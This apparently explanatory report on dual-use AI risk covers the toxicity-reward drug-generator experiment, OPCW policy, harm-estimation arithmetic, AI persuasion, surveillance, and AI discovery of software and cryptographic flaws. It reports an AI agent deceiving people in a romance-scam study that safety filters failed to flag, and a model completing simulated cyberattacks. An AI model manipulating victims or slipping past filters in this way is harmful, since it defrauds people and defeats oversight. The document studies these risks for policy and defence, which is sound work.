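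Even an accurate model can produce a list of toxic molecules that is mostly mistakes. A model might catch 87% of toxic molecules and clear 87% of harmless ones. If one molecule in a hundred is toxic, then out of 10,000 molecules it would correctly flag 87 and wrongly flag 1,287, so only about 6% of the flagged molecules would be toxic. The generator at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals wasn't picking molecules at random, so the share of its flagged molecules that were toxic was probably much higher. But a search for extreme scores tends to turn up molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. The prediction that some new molecules would be deadlier than VX is the least certain part of the result, because the model was extrapolating beyond the agents that people have measured.

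The known agents on the list are better evidence. Their toxicity is well established, and the generator produced them without having seen them in training, although the team had steered it towards compounds like VX. The number 40,000 means much less than its fame suggests, because it depended on the threshold the team chose and how long they ran the generator.

A structure on a screen is also far from being a weapon. According to the OPCW's working group, making a chemical warfare agent has historically required ingredients, specialised equipment, suppliers and the practical knowledge that chemists gain over years of fixing failed reactions and scaling up successful ones. The generator provided none of this. The commentary confused matters by calling the work a "computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons", because a computation can't prove that anyone could make one.

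The computational epidemiologist Chris von Csefalvay objected within weeks, arguing in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the whole fear was misplaced. He called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added, "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

A terrorist group doesn't need a new molecule to kill people. The Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent that dates from the 1930s. A group that can't make an old agent is also unlikely to manage an unfamiliar one. New molecules matter more for governments that have their own chemists and laboratories. The OPCW's working group notes that thousands of possible relatives of the known agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. New agents are also harder to identify, because detectors work largely by comparing a signal with a library of known substances.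 They are therefore useful to a state that wants to avoid blame, and a real problem for inspectors.

Lentzos and her co-authors defended the work mainly as a warning to their own industry. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), presents the commentary as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs. That defence holds despite von Csefalvay's objection, since a company can be careless with its software whether or not anyone needs a new nerve agent, but the defence doesn't show that the danger is large.

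Later retellings often left out these limits. In *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) introduced a podcast interview by writing that the model could design thousands of weapons "equally as toxic as, if not more toxic than" VX, omitting the word "predicted". MIT Technology Review Japan included the 40,000 molecules in an article titled *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons", 2026), though VX is a chemical and the experiment involved no organism. The article adds that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient.

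### Are the practical obstacles shrinking?

The experiment covered only the design of molecules. AI has since spread to later stages of chemistry, and the OPCW's working group spent much of 2025 on this. Planning software can now suggest how to make a given molecule, which used to depend heavily on an experienced chemist. "Cloud laboratories" let customers send instructions over the internet to robots that do the physical work. The working group cites a count of 15 organisations that run them. In "self-driving" laboratories, software also chooses each new experiment based on the last one.

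*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) describes Coscientist, a system built around a language model. With access to documentation, computer code and laboratory robots, Coscientist could design, plan and carry out experiments with limited human help.

These are large gains for honest researchers, especially those without a well-equipped laboratory nearby. The OPCW's working group thinks remote laboratories could also weaken the traditional signs of a weapons programme. Inspectors and customs officers have long watched who buys certain chemicals and equipment, and someone who hires a remote laboratory may buy neither. But a cloud laboratory is a business with staff, customer accounts and records of every job, which creates an opportunity to check orders that a private laboratory doesn't provide. The working group found that automated laboratories were still most common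 in advanced research, although commercial versions were spreading. Its report gives no case of anyone using one to make a chemical weapon.

The practical obstacles of 2022 were real but not permanent, so an assessment that relies on them needs regular updating.

### Should the team have published?

The commentary went through more vetting than most scientific papers. According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before the team submitted it. The team had already left out details of the method, which the journal's reviewers could see, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months. Ekins calls the publication accidental because the journal released the commentary before telling the team.

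These cuts could hide the settings but not the idea of rewarding toxicity, which the company had overlooked for years. Critics of publication can fairly say that the commentary publicized this idea, but capable attackers probably learned little from it. Anyone who builds molecule generators knows that the score penalizes toxicity, and could easily wonder what would happen if the penalty became a reward. Drug companies learned more, because the commentary showed that a firm with good intentions and long experience could fail to ask that question.

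The experiment drew official attention. Within months, Ekins had spoken to White House officials, the Australia Group (an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials) and US defence and energy researchers. The FBI also telephoned him. Lentzos told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the research "could form a useful springboard for policy development in this area".

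In his slides, Ekins credits the commentary with getting more people to engage with dual-use risks, but he also asks whether it should have happened. He now wants researchers, before they begin such a project, to weigh its benefits against its risks, ask whether they should do it at all, and plan how they will share any findings on toxins. He also worries that politicians might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

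Journals are still deciding how to handle such papers. In 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop for editors and scientific societies on publishing computer models of biological systems, which raises the same conflict between openness and caution.

### The ten recommendations of 2023

The commentary had already proposed more ethics training for science and computing students. Hendrix notes in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* that the commentary also called for an industry code of conduct under which companies would train their employees and secure their technology. In February 2023 the same four people published a fuller list in the *Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling*, with ten recommendations for keeping generative AI from creating chemical threats.

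Four of the ten recommendations are about awareness. Developers should learn from the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a code for responsible chemistry that the OPCW's education advisers helped to write, and should seek guidance from institutes that study the ethics of AI. Universities should give computing students more ethical training, and companies should teach their scientists to recognise when a generative model could be misused. A fifth recommendation, that papers should disclose any potential for dual use, has a similar aim.

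Another three recommendations would limit who can use a model and how. Developers could put new users on a waiting list, as OpenAI did at first with its language model GPT-3. They could offer the model only through an online interface, where they can control access and use. Governments or institutions could regulate software in industry and universities to limit access to tools, knowledge and expertise. The remaining two are to keep a human involved in the process and to train models on encrypted data without decrypting it.

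The awareness measures address the thoughtlessness that the experiment exposed, but they would do little to stop someone who already intends harm. Encrypted training protects the data, but someone could still misuse the finished model. Waiting lists and online interfaces are more promising, but the company's own generator was built on, and resembled, open-source programs that anyone could obtain. Disclosure takes little effort, and at least some researchers do it. The Coscientist paper, for example, came with a short study of how its own system could be misused, though there is no evidence that the recommendation prompted it.

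None of the ten calls for developers to remove toxicity prediction. People who had seen firsthand what it could do still kept it and looked for ways to control its use, as one would expect if drug design requires it.

### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers were following the subject before the experiment. They noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and covered it in part of a major report in 2018. In June 2022, three months after the commentary appeared, they held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry that included drug discovery.

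Work on the issue sped up in 2024. In April the Director-General met ten outside experts. AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI and existential risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among those involved. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. A working group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying what AI means for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its report came out in March 2026.

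The working group calls the Urbina experiment widely cited evidence that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemistry. Yet half of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. It wants the organisation to hire data scientists, train inspectors in simulated chemical plants and give staff a secure chatbot. It also wants software to read member states' declarations of their chemical activities, with experts checking the results.

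Several other recommendations deal with misuse. The OPCW would keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools open to the public without user checks. It would talk to these companies about the risks. It would also work with experts from member states to draw up warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of requests or work on highly toxic chemicals for no legitimate reason.

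The working group suggests that OPCW staff explore using AI to map the chemistry around known warfare agents, including possible new ways of making them and the likely toxicity of related molecules. This would come very close to repeating the experiment, but for a defensive purpose. Inspectors could prepare detectors and protective equipment before a new agent appeared, and member states could consider adding it to the treaty's lists, as they did with four entries in 2020. The group also hopes that AI will speed up the search for treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons, which has been slow.

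The OPCW therefore has a legitimate reason to predict which molecules are extremely toxic, though the company's generator is normally set to avoid them. A ban on searching for poisonous molecules would stop the OPCW as well. The results would also need careful guarding, because accurate predictions of undiscovered nerve agents would be at least as useful to an attacker as to an inspector.

The OPCW can't force anyone to adopt safeguards. Its working group acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could help develop certification standards. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) say the group offered a purely scientific and technical assessment and left political considerations to the Director-General and member states.

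Some of those states have begun to respond. In its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW* (March 2026), India asked for consultations on the recommendations. It wanted the OPCW to preserve human oversight and data security in its inspections, and members to consider what the changes would cost. China has put more emphasis on sharing the technology. People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that at a workshop in Hangzhou in September, Vice Minister Xie Yuansheng offered to work with other countries on AI tools that support the ban on chemical weapons, and to help developing countries learn to use them.

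## How does risk vary with context, user and scale?

Few people would object to a chemical weapons inspector having a model that predicts extreme toxicity. Whether a company should also offer it to the public depends on how many people would use it, how many of them mean harm, how much the model would add to what they can already do, and how bad a success would be. Multiplying these four quantities gives a rough estimate:

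*expected extra harm = users × share with harmful intent × uplift × loss per success*

Uplift here is the increase in a malicious user's chance of success, compared with using other available tools. Expected benefit has the same form: number of users × share with a helpful purpose × increase in their chance of success × gain per success.

Risk analysts use similar formulas. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They do this without AI and then with it, and call the difference the marginal risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses "uplift" more broadly than the formula above, to mean the whole difference in yearly expected harm.

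### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can offer a powerful model either to 500 vetted professionals or to 10 million members of the public. Suppose also that the vetting achieves nothing, so 1 person in 100,000 is malicious in both groups. The model raises each malicious person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and the average user gains $10 from it.

| | 500 vetted users | 10 million members of the public |
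|---|---|---|
| Expected malicious users | 0.005 | 100 |
| Expected extra successes | 0.000005 | 0.1 |
| Total benefit | $5,000 | $100 million |
| Loss per success at which harm equals benefit | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The public release has 20,000 times as many users as the small one, so it brings 20,000 times the benefit and 20,000 times as many extra successes. For either release, harm exceeds benefit once a single success costs more than $1 billion. By this arithmetic, a company that rejects the public release only because of its number of users should reject the small one too.

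Vetting helps when it changes one of the other numbers. If it cut the malicious share to 1 in a million, the break-even loss for the vetted group would rise to $10 billion. Professionals may also gain far more than $10 each, which would raise the break-even loss further. Since 99,999 of every 100,000 people in the example are honest, any filter that a provider applies to everyone's requests will mostly affect honest people.

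### Uplift depends on the user's skill

The example gives every malicious user the same uplift, which is unrealistic. Suppose that of the 100 malicious members of the public, 99 are novices and one is an expert. If the model raises each novice's chance of success by 1 in 10,000 and the expert's by 1 in 20, the expected number of extra successes is about 0.06, and the expert accounts for more than four-fifths of it. A different model that works mainly as a tutor might raise each novice's chance by 1 in 500 and the expert's not at all. The expected number would then be about 0.2, all of it from novices.

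Skill also complicates vetting, because checks on professional credentials select for skilled users. If all 500 vetted users were experts with an uplift of 1 in 20, the expected number of extra successes in that group would be 0.00025, which is still very small but fifty times the figure in the table.

Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have compared AI with people at several levels of skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI model or a human persuader. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions.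 An ordinary person would therefore gain nearly twice as much as an elite debater by handing the persuading over to AI. The experiments don't show how much either would gain by working with AI.

AI's effect on cybercrime risk varies by type of attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types and estimated that the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of them. AI didn't consistently help either low-skill or high-skill attackers more. No single factor explained most of the increase, which came from more attackers, attempts, successes and damage, in proportions that varied by type of attack. A regulator who assumes that the danger comes mainly from novices, or mainly from experts, will be wrong about some attacks.

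### Persuasive writing in a health campaign and a fraud

Context changes the numbers in the formula even when the ability stays the same. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI conversation as a public health tool. HPV is the virus behind almost all cervical cancer. The team randomly divided 180 Chinese middle school classes in half and gave the parents of girls in one half a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine. The analysis covered 2,671 parents. Within two weeks, 7.1% of those with the chatbot had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of those without it.

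That is an uplift of 5.3 percentage points, or about 53 extra bookings and vaccinations for every 1,000 parents. Most were bookings, since only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine by the end. Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate didn't rise detectably compared with the other group, so the chatbot may mainly have prompted people who were already willing.

Criminals want the same patient, well-informed conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, a scam in which fraudsters spend weeks befriending or courting someone by text before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The study draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust, work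 that a language model can do.

The team then asked 22 volunteers to exchange messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI agent's requests and 18% of the human's, though with so few volunteers, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. They also reported trusting the AI agent more. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, because supportive conversation is "benign in isolation".

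The loss from each success differs greatly between the two uses. A parent who regrets a booking can cancel it, while victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that it would be hard for a developer to remove a model's capacity for dishonest persuasion while keeping the honest kind. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinions shifted, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Training a model to be accurate would hinder a propagandist who needs false statistics, but it would do less to stop a romance scammer, who lies mostly about his identity, which the model can't check.

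AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This reduces the threat to an election months away but offers little protection against fraud, because a victim has to stay convinced only until the money has left the account. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. When the team asked about a new donation four and a half months later, that effect had also disappeared, but the charity already had the original donations.

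### Image analysis in rescue, surveillance and war

In June 2026, two hikers did not return from a walk in the mountains near Jindabyne, Australia. Fire and Rescue NSW (2026) sent a drone after dark, and its AI software detected them in the bush. A thermal camera confirmed the find, and a ground crew led them to safety. NDTV reports that AI also detected a few red pixels in drone photographs of a mountain, which turned out to be the helmet of a climber who had been missing for nearly a year. The team recovered his body after a search of less than 72 hours. Checking the images by eye would have taken weeks.

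Software that can find a lost hiker can also find someone who is hiding. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied how often research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, leads to surveillance. They read 100 research papers and 100 patents that cited such papers, and found that 90% of them described extracting data about people. They also searched a much larger collection by computer and found that, among papers that later patents cited, the share cited in at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

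These figures show that surveillance is a normal application of the field, but they overstate how much of the field is harmful, because rescue drones and cars that brake for pedestrians also extract data about people. Nature Asia's (2025) announcement of the *Nature* version of the study lists driverless cars and robotics among the uses of computer vision. Kalluri and colleagues also identified surveillance patents by searching for certain words, and a patent doesn't show that anyone built the product.

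The US military's Maven system shows how much the uses of one application can change. It began in 2017 to help analysts review huge volumes of surveillance imagery and video, and grew into a platform for intelligence and targeting, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, intercepted communications, and satellite and drone images into one picture of the battlefield. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was also using it for logistics, supply chains and budgets.

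Risk has to be assessed for each task, because the same organisation uses the same system to order spare parts and to choose bombing targets. Knowing what a system can do is not enough to judge the risk, and knowing who uses it may not be enough either.

### When scale changes the verdict

Benefit and harm rise together with the number of users only if losses add up and gains can make up for them. This isn't true of irreversible losses. Suppose the figures in the invented example are yearly. Over ten years, the public release brings a 63% chance of at least one extra success, against 1 in 20,000 for the vetted group. If a success is a fraud that costs $10,000, the benefits easily outweigh it. If it is a catastrophe from which a country can't recover, the country can't collect the benefits of later years, so a 63% chance is intolerable even if the average looks favourable.

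Adding up gains and losses also leaves out who gains and who loses. A driver accepts the risk of a crash in return for the use of the car, but the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model. A company could compensate the few people harmed in a small trial, but the losses from a public release could exceed everything the company owns, and the victims would have to bear the rest.

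Other losses grow faster than use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), written during a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could do with the company's models. He points out that the US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do so for a whole population. Ten records about a person form 45 pairs and a hundred records form 4,950, so ten times the data offers 110 times as many possible connections.

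Surveillance used to be limited because an agency had only so many analysts to make those connections. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that US federal law does little to replace that limit. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Amodei accepts the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for domestic mass surveillance, which he considers incompatible with democratic values. His distinction depends on who is being watched as well as on scale, and a foreigner whose records end up in such a system might reasonably reject it.

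Finally, some losses arise only when many people do the same thing. Imagine 1,000 hospitals whose separate computer systems each fail on one day in 1,000. On an average day one hospital is in trouble, and it can send patients to its neighbours. Now suppose all 1,000 buy the same AI model, which fails equally often. No single hospital's purchase looks dangerous, and the total number of lost hospital days is unchanged, but all the hospitals now fail on the same day, when none can take another's patients.

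### Harms with no misuser

The formula wrongly puts the expected harm in the hospital example at zero, because nobody there means any harm and the share of users with harmful intent is therefore zero. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which 75 experts contributed to, treats malicious use as only one of three main groups of risk. The other two are malfunctions, such as faulty products and biased decisions, and effects on society as a whole, including lost jobs, lost privacy and heavy dependence on a few systems.

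For malfunctions, a better formula is uses × chance of a harmful error × loss per error. The total harm can be large even when errors are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million people each ask a model 100 health questions a year, and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury. The model then contributes to 1,000 serious injuries a year. Punishing users would not prevent these injuries, because the people who asked were trying to get well. Developers can reduce them by testing the model, correcting it and warning users about its weaknesses, as manufacturers do with other products.

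Errors also matter in war, where users intend violence, but not against the wrong people. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) links error-prone predictions by the Israeli military's AI systems to a high civilian death toll in Gaza. Those systems weren't foundation models, but the paper warns that armed forces are now adopting foundation models for similar work, and argues that a fixation on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has distracted policymakers from this danger. Critics also blamed overreliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths in Iran, while the White House maintained that every target was legitimate. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may one day be essential to defence, but he objects to them now mainly because he considers today's models too unreliable to power them.

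Khlaaf and colleagues also describe how personal data collected for ordinary business can lead to harm. Companies collect it to choose advertisements and answer searches, and some of it ends up in the training data of commercial models. The same data can help an army or a foreign government identify and locate people. Punishing misuse would leave the data in place, so the paper proposes removing personal data before training.

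Power can also shift without misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if two rival campaigns have equal access to the most persuasive AI, the company supplying the model could tilt the contest by deciding which positions it will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and local activists compete with wealthy rivals.

### What the formula leaves out

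The calculation counts any unforeseen use as zero, whether it would have saved lives or taken them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards kinds of attack that have happened before, so it could miss a new kind, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. They also think it probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

Intent is even harder to measure. Convictions are a poor guide to how many people have malicious aims. Gressel and colleagues, for example, cite a figure that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of those behind romance-baiting. The number can also grow, because a crime that becomes easier attracts more people. Murray and colleagues admit that their model doesn't capture this effect. In the invented example, doubling the uplift doubles the expected harm, but the harm would quadruple if the better odds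 also doubled the number of people who tried.

Even careful estimates of risk can differ widely. For one type of ransomware attack, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from nine human experts with those from a language model playing five experts. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The humans also disagreed with one another far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that critics could find the estimate they disputed, which is difficult when a risk is described only as "significant".

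Better data wouldn't settle what to include in the last factor, the loss per success. The cybercrime models measure economic damage in dollars, which suits ransomware but not the loss of privacy. A health ministry counts an extra vaccination as a benefit, while a parent who opposes the vaccine may count it as a harm. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* that deciding which risks are acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgment. They argue that a developer's engineers and managers shouldn't make the moral judgment alone, and should find out what society as a whole would accept.

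## Who gains when AI finds flaws in software and cryptography?

In computer security, helpful and harmful uses of a model both start with finding a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner would not allow, such as read private records.

An AI developer could try to help defenders more than attackers by restricting what a model does after it finds a flaw, for example by letting it point out flaws but not demonstrate that they are real. This would slow some attackers down, but defenders need demonstrations too, because some suspected flaws turn out to be harmless and the people who maintain a program have little time for false alarms. If the model returned only a repaired program, with no explanation, a careful reader could still find the flaw by comparing the two versions.

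### From discovery to an installed repair

Who benefits when a flaw is found depends on what happens next. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the maintainers, who write and release a fix, called a patch, which users then have to install. By convention the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to update.

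Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 0, the maintainers release a patch on day 14, and a hospital installs it on day 60. An attacker who finds the same flaw on day 30 has 30 days to use it against the hospital, even though a patch already exists, while one who finds it on day 90 is too late. The defender's discovery protects the hospital only if the hospital installs the patch before an attacker finds the flaw.

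Who gains depends on access to the code as well as the model. Anyone can read open-source software, so a volunteer and a criminal with equally good models start on equal terms. A company that keeps its code secret can search it more easily than an outsider can. The AI company Anthropic covers open-source programs in its policy on reporting flaws, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, but closed-source ones only where it has permission to examine them.

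### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

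Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer couldn't remove the dangerous ability without making the model worse at programming.

Anthropic instead limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. In May it added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

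According to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

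Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws that its models found in the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
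| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws others had already reported and flaws maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. In May, the figure for serious flaws alone was 14% (75 of 530). Anthropic said then that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure window, that it had probably missed some patches released without an announcement, and that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. The disclosure window was a weaker explanation by November, though some of the reports must have been recent. Several maintainers confirmed the overload, telling Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports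 more slowly.

Companies seem to repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers who used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 in a security tool patched over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the open-source total in the table. The comparison is rough because the companies' flaws may have been easier or less serious. Still, it suggests that there are too few people to check and repair code, and that a model better at finding flaws won't solve this.

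Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched because maintainers have released fixes, but it warns that users may not have widely installed them. Some users may therefore still be exposed to these flaws.

### What outsiders make of the results

Most of the evidence on Mythos comes from Anthropic or its partners. Anthropic also reports a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. This result is about the model's ability to attack, so it supports Anthropic's caution more directly than its hopes for defence.

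Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, is much more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months. It concluded that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws but that the data contained many discrepancies. For example, Anthropic updated the ledger only in occasional batches, so the date it gave for revealing a flaw wasn't necessarily the date outsiders could see it.

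Anthropic has responded to the demand for details by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match. This prevents Anthropic from inventing or rewriting a finding afterwards, but it can't show how serious the flaw is until then. The company has also corrected its own figures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates.

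If Schneier is right about other models, withholding Mythos gave defenders less time than Anthropic thought, because attackers could already use comparable models. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. In October 2026 the company opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals through three levels of access.

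### An attack and three defences in lattice cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets people check who sent them. It relies on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve without the right key. A large quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind today's internet encryption, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

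Anthropic had already shown in July 2026 that Mythos Preview could do original work in cryptography. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's selection process. Almost all the benefit went to defenders, because no system in production depended on HAWK and nobody had to replace it in working products.

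On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes an attack on certain structured lattices, which have a mathematical pattern that makes encryption more efficient but may also help attackers. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier.

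A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment the same day. The attack needs a quantum computer, and the work it requires grows "quasi-polynomially". For a lattice with a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the work grows roughly like *n* to the power of log *n*. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by about 131,000. If the work grew like 2 to the power of *n*, the same doubling would multiply it by a 78-digit number. Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

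ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, keep *n* at 256 and add components to reach higher levels of security. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks require much less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

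To make this estimate, the group used AI models to help improve the attack. It had to help attackers in theory to tell defenders how serious the threat was. The group expects others to improve the attack further, but says it is not yet clear whether those improvements will make systems that people use easier to break.

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. It also recommended designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the move. Anthropic was a little more cautious, still ranking the two standards among the strongest available but somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run.

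Failed attacks are useful to defenders too. Anthropic reported finding no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argued that the lattice result should, if anything, increase confidence, since the laboratories are examining the standards and this is the best they have found. That inference depends on how thorough the search was, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, what withstood attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

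### Weaknesses that nobody has published

More worrying discoveries became public the same week. On 2 December ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three US government bodies that lead on cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

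The companies haven't said which methods are affected. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the government's guidance that some common elliptic-curve methods are probably weaker than people thought. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies haven't broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

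A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is harder to repair than a coding mistake, because it affects every program that uses the method and a small correction can't remove it. Organisations have to replace the method everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. A new method can't protect messages that spies copied before the change. The National Security Agency, the US code-breaking agency, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decode when they can.

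The two laboratories made their discoveries independently and within months of each other, which suggests that others could follow. VandeHei reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress, and that the government asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. According to Reuters' sources in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, all three companies paused it, and the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" for itself at important findings.

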